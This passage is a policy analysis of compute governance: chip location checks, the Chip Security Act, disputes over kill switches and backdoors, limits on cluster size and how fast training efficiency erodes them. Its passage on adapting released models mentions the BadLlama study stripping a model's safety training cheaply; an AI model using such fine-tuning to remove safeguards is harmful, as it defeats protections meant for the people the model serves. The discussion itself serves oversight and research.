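Chips could instead regularly detect whether neighbouring chips are still there. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that do this, so the operator knows they are together without knowing exactly where they are. This could show that somebody had removed a server from a registered group, but it would not reveal a secret group whose chips never reported to anyone.

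#### Chips that do not answer

A chip that is switched off cannot reply, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the timing of replies reveals little during shipping and storage. A chip may also be running without an internet connection. When a chip does reply, the reply doesn't show who is using it remotely or what for.

The authority has to decide how to treat a chip that doesn't reply. In a commercial data centre, a chip normally runs all day, so a week without a reply is a good reason to call the operator. A gaming PC may be offline because its owner is on holiday. Someone training a model in secret can leave their machines offline too, so a duty to reply would produce records about millions of honest gamers and very little about the person the authority is looking for.

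Those records would reveal more than the timing alone. Each reply comes with an internet address, which the service provider can often match to a household, and regular replies show when somebody is using the computer. A stolen key would also let an attacker impersonate the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

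### Data-centre chips first

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET examined how location checks could help enforce export controls on powerful AI chips. They found that the best methods were timing a chip's replies and inspecting it in person. They recommended timing, the more cost-effective of the two, supplemented by a small number of inspections. An inspector can find out why a chip did not reply. IAPS similarly suggests using video or on-site checks only when the timing looks wrong, and warns that an owner could stage a video or fake one with AI.

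This arrangement suits data-centre chips much better than gaming cards. A data-centre operator has staff who can install software and explain a fault, and the location of a server hall reveals little about anyone's private life. Some companies already do this for their own purposes. The Reuters article *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cites two people with direct knowledge who said Google tracks the location of AI chips in its data centres for security.

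Nvidia now also has a location-tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, that customers install themselves. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the confidential computing capabilities* relays a Reuters report that the software estimates where a chip is from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool and would check sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, equal to about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

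### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require a check of this kind for chips that leave the United States. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act in March 2026. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill also included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

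Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval the measure needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence bill. Her sources said the negotiators had changed it very little. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or passed the bill.

As introduced in 2025, the US Senate bill was stricter than later versions, giving the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a 28 June version for the House defence bill, would allow a year and accept other methods. Exporters might be able to replace timing with regular audits of the buyer's site, or with statements from a trusted company that every chip is accounted for.

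Huizenga's text would cover far fewer chips than Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, suggested when she described its purpose as tagging "any chip that leaves the United States". It excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, the same test that US officials apply to the RTX 4090. An exporter could therefore send an RTX 5090 abroad without a location check, but not the much slower L4 server card. Unless the final text differs on this point, the Act will not cover gaming cards.

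It also excludes chips inside the United States, so it would not help find a hidden cluster in Ohio. For exported chips, the department could record each chip's location and current user, and require sellers and distributors to supply this information. That record would be the closest thing yet to a government register of AI chips, although most of the users listed would be companies.

Huizenga's text also addresses fears of remote shutdown. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely, or a location check that needs new hardware. However, the text would not stop the department from requiring either under other powers. The department would also have to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could then require some of them. A drafter who wants to rule out kill switches for owners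 below the line should prohibit them explicitly.

### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia summed up its position in August 2025 as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal security. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued that a built-in control for governments would be a permanent weakness that hackers could find too. He did not object to optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

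The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar argument about location checks. Manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and abroad, so an attacker who broke the mechanism might locate chips in American military and government systems, or even disable them.

Supporters of the Act reply that timing software can report a chip's location without controlling the chip. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, points out that working prototypes already exist on H100s and that chips already report their temperature and power use. Trade associations want engineers to validate the technology at global scale before the law requires it, but the group objects that nobody can do this without deploying it first. The group's reply is convincing for software that only measures delays, provided outside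 experts can inspect the code. It doesn't address the objection that, with kill switches, a single stolen key could stop thousands of machines.

Nvidia may also be less worried about feasibility than its industry association, which called the requirements potentially unworkable in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

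China has raised the same suspicion. In July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, saying American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation. A reader commenting on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) asked how a remote shutdown would work, since a GPU does not handle a computer's network connection.

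The accusation may have been unfounded, but the suspicion was understandable. Fudzilla, a technology news site, describes American trackers hidden in server shipments, and members of Congress were proposing location checks at the time. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese owners would have to accept mechanisms in chips designed by an American company. They are unlikely to do so unless Chinese engineers can examine the design and help choose who holds the keys.

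### How long built-in controls would take

Engineers could build more into a chip than a location check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes features that would verify how a cluster is connected and, if the rules allowed it, limit how many chips can work together. The hardware itself would then enforce a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. This would not stop open projects like Covenant-72B, because their participants work mostly alone.

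MIRI's figure of two to five years to develop robust mechanisms comes from a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne and colleagues. It applies to mechanisms meant to withstand a capable state that might try to break them in secret but would suffer badly if caught. Less secure versions could be ready within months.

In 2025, the MIRI team knew of no significant progress since the estimate, so it restarted the two to five years from then. Aarne and colleagues estimate that manufacturers would then need about four years to produce enough secure chips. MIRI hopes that engineers could refit existing chips in one to two years if the authority already knew where they were. The total is three to seven years with refitting, or six to nine with new chips.

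Progress since then has mostly been on the less secure mechanisms. Fleet Intelligence can detect which country a chip is in, and the fingerprinting prototype might replace keys that a thief could extract. Neither has been shown to resist a government with physical access to the chips. A drafter in late 2026 can ask for location checks on data-centre chips fairly soon, but a secure lock may not exist before the end of the decade.

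### Leaving larger clusters where they are

Secure chips would matter most to owners just above the line, such as the hospital with 24 H100s in its basement. With remote monitoring, the hospital could keep its machines and patient records on site, and inspectors would need to visit less often.

The lightest version would only require reporting. Each chip would keep a signed count of its operations and of the chips it had worked with, and the hospital would send the totals to the authority every month. The authority would learn roughly as much as it would from a sealed case and a power meter, without anyone having to visit. The hospital would lose little control, but it could no longer install its own low-level software on the chips, since altered software could falsify the count.

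A stronger version would stop the chip from running without permission. Foster has said he will propose a bill in 2027 under which advanced processors would need a licence and have to verify it before connecting. An owner would then depend on the licensing office for as long as the machine lasted. If the office made a mistake, was attacked or had a dispute with the owner's government, the hospital's models would stop working.

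The length of the licence determines how serious a failure at the licensing office would be. If the chips store a 90-day licence, the hospital can work offline and would hardly notice a week-long failure. In 90 days its 24 chips could complete less than a fifth of a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the authority would have time to refuse a renewal. An owner with 1,000 H100s could finish the whole run in 12 days and would need a licence that lasted two or three days at most. Large clusters would therefore be much more exposed to an interruption, and their owners might prefer an inspector in the building.

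For small clusters, reporting without a lock seems better. The hospital gives up some privacy about how much it computes, but nobody can switch off its machines from another country. The drafter should also let owners choose a monitored facility or regular visits instead, because a hospital that bought its chips outright may reasonably refuse to let anyone modify them.

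## Revising the line as chips and models improve

The figures so far describe the chips and training methods of 2025 and 2026. Since then, gaming cards have become faster, developers have learned to train equally capable models with less computing, and better models that run on a home PC have appeared. These changes call for different responses, so a drafter has to treat them separately. Faster cards are a reason to raise a fixed line because they bring ordinary owners closer to it, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it because it makes unmonitored chips more dangerous. A limit on clusters does very little about models that run on one card.

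### Faster gaming cards

The table shows Nvidia's fastest gaming card in each of the last three generations. The RTX 3090's score comes from its published speed of 142 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

| Card | Launch | TPP | H100-equivalents | Power (watts) | TPP per watt | Number needed to pass the limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 2,272 | 0.14 | 350 | 6.5 | 112 |
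| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 5,285 | 0.33 | 450 | 11.7 | 48 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 575 | 11.7 | 38 |

Between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090, the top score grew by about 28 percent a year. At that rate, it would reach 15,840, one H100-equivalent, in mid-2028. But this projection is based on only three cards. Growth was 51 percent a year between the first two, which would move the date to early 2027, and 11 percent between the last two, which would move it to 2033.

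Nvidia's gaming cards also improve in steps, with each new generation. If a generation arrives every 26 months and is 1.7 times as fast as the last, the spring 2027 card would score about 11,500 and the mid-2029 card about 19,800. On those assumptions, no gaming card would match an H100 before 2029.

The power figures suggest that even this may be optimistic. The RTX 4090 gained a lot from a better manufacturing process. The RTX 5090 does no more arithmetic per watt than the RTX 4090 and is faster because it draws more power. At that efficiency, a card that matched an H100 would need about 1,360 watts, too much for most home PCs. Cheaper cards have hardly improved. The RTX 5070 Ti of 2025 scores about 2,800, the same as the RTX 4070 Ti Super of 2024.

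A fixed limit of 16 H100-equivalents would not affect individual gamers for years. On the 28 percent trend, four top cards in one workstation would pass it around 2034 and a single card around 2040. Organisations would reach the limits much sooner. If the internet café replaced its 60 RTX 5090s with cards 1.7 times as fast, it would have about 43 H100-equivalents and exceed even the higher limit of 32 for separate personal computers.

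The threshold for recording sales would become a nuisance before the limit itself does. By about 2029, a threshold of 15,000 TPP per sale could cover everyone who buys a single top card.

### When home computers overtook an export limit

US officials had this problem in the 1990s, when they measured computers' performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporters to about 50 countries, including China and Russia, needed a licence for computers above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian customers and above 2,000 for military ones. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, Congress also required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries. The president could raise that figure only after giving Congress 180 days to consider the change.

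In July 1999 the Clinton administration announced higher limits, including a notification level of 6,500. About two months later Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and home users that was rated above 2,000. Apple advertised it as a supercomputer and showed it surrounded by tanks. Because the 180 days did not end until January 2000, Apple had to sell it under a limit that the government had already decided to raise.

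The following spring, Japan's trade ministry classed Sony's PlayStation 2 games console as a general-purpose product with possible military uses, because its graphics hardware might help to guide a missile. Anyone exporting more than 50,000 yen worth needed permission. One console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could take one abroad without permission, but not two.

The US government kept raising its civilian limit for the same group of countries, to 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002, which was 27 times the 1996 limit. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, had already concluded in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that the system did not work. It objected that the rules judged each machine separately, so a buyer could link many uncontrolled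 computers into a more powerful one.

The MIRI draft avoids that mistake by adding up the chips in a cluster. The delay in 1999 is the more useful warning, because the procedure was too slow even though everyone involved could see that ordinary computers were about to pass the limit. But raising an export limit was easy to justify once foreign buyers could get similar computers anywhere. That justification does not apply to a limit meant to stop dangerous training, because a cluster does not become safer when more people can afford one.

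### Training the same model with less computing

Researchers measure gains in training efficiency by how much less computing a developer needs each year to reach the same level of ability. The MIRI draft bans training at a hundred times the level where monitoring begins, so the time until an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP could produce what 10²⁴ produces today is:

time in years = log 100 ÷ log (yearly gain)

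The answer depends heavily on which estimate of the yearly gain a drafter uses. The best-known, which MIRI cites, is about three times a year and comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and another group of colleagues, gives six times using its main method. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025.

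| Yearly gain | Source | Time until 10²² FLOP matches 10²⁴ today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 4.2 years | Data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2.6 years | A key step relies on 12 models from Meta's Llama family |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 2 years | A personal judgment, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times |
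| 20 times | MIRI, best guess | 1.5 years | Likely range of 2 to 200 times |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | Very few models at each level of ability |

The guess of ten times comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that reviews the estimates. It reports that published ranges run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, mainly because developers rarely disclose how much computing they used. One of the author's own models assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic showed that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

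#### How MIRI got 60 times

For each level on a widely used index of model ability, MIRI picked out the models that reached that level with less training computing than any before them, and drew a line through them. The slope of the line is the yearly gain in training efficiency. The median gain is 16 times a year, while an average weighted by how much the analyst trusted each level is about 60 times.

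Estimates for individual levels range from about two times a year to 30,000. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable. He also attributed the high result to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but withdrew that point after a second calculation without them still gave 44 times. His other objections are harder to answer. Developers tune newer models to do well on the tests, test questions leak into training data, and newer models often do more computing when they answer, which the method does not count.

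Even so, Shah agrees that a threefold efficiency gain per year is too low an estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The MIRI analysis predicted that within a year, by September 2026, someone would match it with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³, or a thirteenth. For a drafter these forecasts are nearly the same, and both imply much faster progress than the rate Scher and colleagues used to defend their treaty.

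#### Why the highest rates may overstate the danger

The 60-times figure measures how quickly developers catch up with an ability that others have already achieved. Catching up is easier than getting ahead, partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability and took 3 percent of the computing to train. But someone has to train the larger model first, and distillation does not give the small model abilities that the larger one lacks.

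This distinction matters a great deal under the MIRI draft, which aims to prevent anyone from building a model more capable than existing ones. If the ban held, a violator could use distillation to approach the best existing models with little compute but would need other methods to surpass them. The catch-up rate is the right one for a drafter who thinks existing models are already dangerous. It is probably too high for the MIRI draft's purpose, though nobody has measured the alternative rate well.

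Small clusters may also gain less from better algorithms than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly finds that some improvements help little, or even do harm, until training reaches a large scale. If this is generally true, an owner with 16 H100s cannot count on the full gain measured at large laboratories. But the transformer experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the level at which monitoring would begin, so they are weak evidence about clusters near the line.

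Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The authorities would have plenty of warning if progress were steady, but they might have almost none before another invention like the transformer.

A drafter could reasonably plan for a three- to tenfold gain each year and keep a way to react quickly if the gain is higher.

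### The line meets the home PC

To keep the two-year wait for a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today, the authority would have to divide the limit by the yearly gain every year. The table compares the resulting limit with the performance of the fastest gaming card, starting with an RTX 5090 and assuming that performance grows 28 percent a year. All figures are in H100-equivalents.

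| Years after the rule begins | Limit needed if training gets 3 times as efficient each year | Limit needed at 10 times | Fastest gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.016 | 0.89 |

A single gaming card would exceed the limit within three years at the lower rate and in less than two at the higher rate. Faster cards contribute very little to how soon this happens. At the lower rate, the limit would fall below an RTX 5090 after 3.3 years even if gaming cards stopped improving, compared with 2.7 years if they kept improving on trend.

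By the same calculation, halving the limit to eight H100-equivalents offsets less than eight months of progress if progress is threefold a year, and less than four months if it is tenfold. If a university lab gave up a server to meet the lower limit, the world would gain only a few months.

Scher and colleagues write that, if the trend continued, any regime that wasn't draconian could last only a few years before ordinary computers became dangerous. This is their main argument for banning research that makes training more efficient. Many readers will find that ban harder to accept than inspections of data centres. It would also cover the design of faster AI chips, and they suggest that the authority might extend it to consumer hardware that is good at training.

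The ban would have to reach well beyond algorithms. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured gain comes from better training data, since a tenfold yearly gain would otherwise mean that designs had improved a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3. The MIRI draft defines training methods to include data selection and data generation. But collecting better data looks much like ordinary business, and an inspector would struggle to tell a company tidying its records from one preparing them for a more efficient training run.

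A drafter who rejects the research ban can still use a hardware limit, but should present it as a measure that will work for only a few years. With the ban in place, the limit can stay at the same number for much longer, provided somebody checks that the ban works.

### What already runs at home

A single gaming card can already run very capable models. Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one card, such as the RTX 5090, with the best models anywhere. On several tests, the single-card models matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on a general index of ability in December 2024. Less than eight months later, a model that could run on one card, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 53.

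The lag is hard to measure precisely. The Alibaba model had not quite caught up with o1 on a test of difficult science questions, scoring 71 to o1's 75. Developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, and Epoch AI warns that the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

Those data end in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* still put the lag at a year or less. A newer measurement covers all downloadable models, whatever hardware they need. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, compared with its earlier estimate of 5 to 22 months. Many of these downloadable models are much too large for a gaming card, but some of those would still fit on a few desktop computers with a lot of memory, or on an unmonitored server.

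If the lag on home hardware stayed the same, models running on a single card would match a leading model from December 2026 sometime between June and December 2027. An agreement that stopped large training runs would break this pattern because no new leading models would appear. Home models could keep approaching the best models released before the agreement, especially if developers had published those models' files.

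Running them would also keep getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score has been falling five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about a threefold gain a year to more efficient methods of running models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

#### Adapting a released model

Owners can change these models as well as run them. A common method compresses the original parameters, keeps them fixed, and trains a small set of extra ones. Adapting a model with 30 billion parameters to ten million tokens of text takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. An RTX 5090 running at a quarter of its 8-bit peak could finish in about two and a half hours.

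The monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is more than 5,000 times the computing this small adaptation needs. Lowering it far enough to catch such a job would require students to get permission for their projects. Small adaptations can still be harmful, because they can easily remove a developer's safety training. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed it from one of Meta's models for less than $200.

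Scher and colleagues accept that if a released model were dangerous simply to run, governments would need more invasive controls than a limit on clusters. For models like that, whether a developer may publish the files matters far more than whether the limit is 16 chips or eight.

### Whether computing is a fair measure of danger

Some critics doubt that any threshold of this kind is worth revising. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number will soon single out the wrong models.

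Part of her evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, surpassed Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters released a year earlier, in 2023. The MIRI analysis gives a newer example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which outperformed a model that the company had released seven and a half months earlier and trained with about ten times as much computing.

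Hooker also pointed out that developers can improve a finished model in ways not included in a count of training operations, such as letting it use tools or spend longer on an answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a single improvement made after the main training run often helps as much as 5 to 30 times more training computing would. Hooker recommended thresholds that change with the field, such as one set at a percentile of recent models, and a risk score that combines computing with other measures.

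Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that the amount of computing used in training is a crude proxy for risk. But regulators can calculate it before training begins, it is hard to fake, and a threshold spares small developers. They therefore recommend it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. They would not use it alone to decide what a developer must do.

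This defence works for the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk but lets its developer argue otherwise. It works less well for the MIRI draft, which bans a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP regardless of what the model can do, apart from approved exceptions. Scher and colleagues would answer that a filter followed by tests fails if the first dangerous model causes an irreversible catastrophe. Whether that answer persuades a reader depends on how likely they think such a catastrophe is, and Hooker's evidence cannot settle that likelihood.

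One of her objections does not apply to a limit on hardware, because such a limit restricts everything an owner does with the chips. Someone who uses more computing to produce better answers still has only 16 H100-equivalents to do it with. Her main point still applies, because the same 16 chips can train a better model every year.

Her percentile threshold would not work here. If the line covered the most powerful five percent of clusters, it would rise whenever companies built bigger data centres, even if small clusters had become more dangerous.

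### Who may change the number

#### Fixed review dates

A rule can require a review every few years and keep the limit fixed between reviews, so that owners know how long a purchase will stay legal. The MIRI draft provides for a review conference every three years, according to MIRI's summary, and any fundamental change needs an amendment that all members of the Executive Council accept.

Revising the line every three years suits gaming cards, whose top score would roughly double in that time. It is much too slow for training efficiency, which would improve 27-fold at the lowest estimate and 1,000-fold at a rate of tenfold a year. The 180-day wait in 1999 caused only embarrassment over a desktop computer, but a similar delay in lowering a safety limit could let someone finish the training run the limit was meant to prevent.

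#### Automatic indexing

The law could instead set the threshold for recording gaming-card sales by formula, for example at twice the TPP of the fastest gaming card on the market. That would be about 13,400 TPP today and would rise automatically when a faster card appeared, so shops would not have to record single-card purchases. Data-centre chips should keep a separate fixed threshold. Otherwise, a gaming card with a TPP of 19,800 would raise the shared threshold to 39,600, and someone could buy two H100s without a record.

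Indexing works there because manufacturers publish the speeds and a mistake does little harm. It would fail for the main limit, which would have to follow training efficiency. A formula based on efficiency tripling each year would put the limit at 1.8 H100-equivalents after two years, about four RTX 5090s. With MIRI's best guess of a 20-fold gain each year, the limit would be 0.04, about a tenth of one card. A legislature could not responsibly set this limit by formula when experts disagree so much about the input. Developers could also influence the limit by hiding their best methods.

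#### An expert body

Under the MIRI draft, the coalition's technical body proposes changes to the size of a covered cluster, and either the United States or China can veto them. The body may test new models to see whether the training thresholds are still right, though detailed results stay secret by default. In an emergency, its Director-General can change the limit immediately, but the change needs the Executive Council's approval to last beyond thirty days.

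This is the fastest of the three procedures, and the only one that can respond to an unexpected invention. But 30 days is too short to move hardware, and the draft otherwise allows 120. If the Director-General lowered the limit from 16 to eight, a hospital with 12 H100s might still be moving its servers when the change expired. An emergency change should therefore require owners only to report their chips and accept seals. The duty to move them could begin once the Council agreed.

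A government whose companies own many small clusters could use its veto to block a lower limit, even if the evidence supported one. Member governments of the European Union have less power to block changes. The European Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as algorithms and hardware improve, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, objects. A similar rule would make the MIRI limit easier to lower, but the United States and China seem unlikely to give an international body that power over their own companies.

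#### A combined procedure

The best arrangement seems to be an expert body with limited discretion. It would review the main limit every year and publish its estimate of training efficiency and the accuracy of its previous forecast. Allowances for gaming cards would follow a formula. After an ordinary reduction, owners who bought their chips lawfully would get at least a year to move them, with seals and visits in the meantime.

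The law should also set a minimum threshold that the body cannot go below on its own. Two H100-equivalents would be sensible because that allows a workstation with four RTX 5090s. A lower threshold would start to bring inspectors into private homes, which elected representatives should have to approve openly.

If training became three times as efficient each year, the body would reach this minimum in less than two years. If it became ten times as efficient each year, that would take about eleven months. The legislature would then have to inspect personal computers, restrict research and the release of models more tightly, or accept that people with unmonitored hardware could train models the original rule was meant to prevent.
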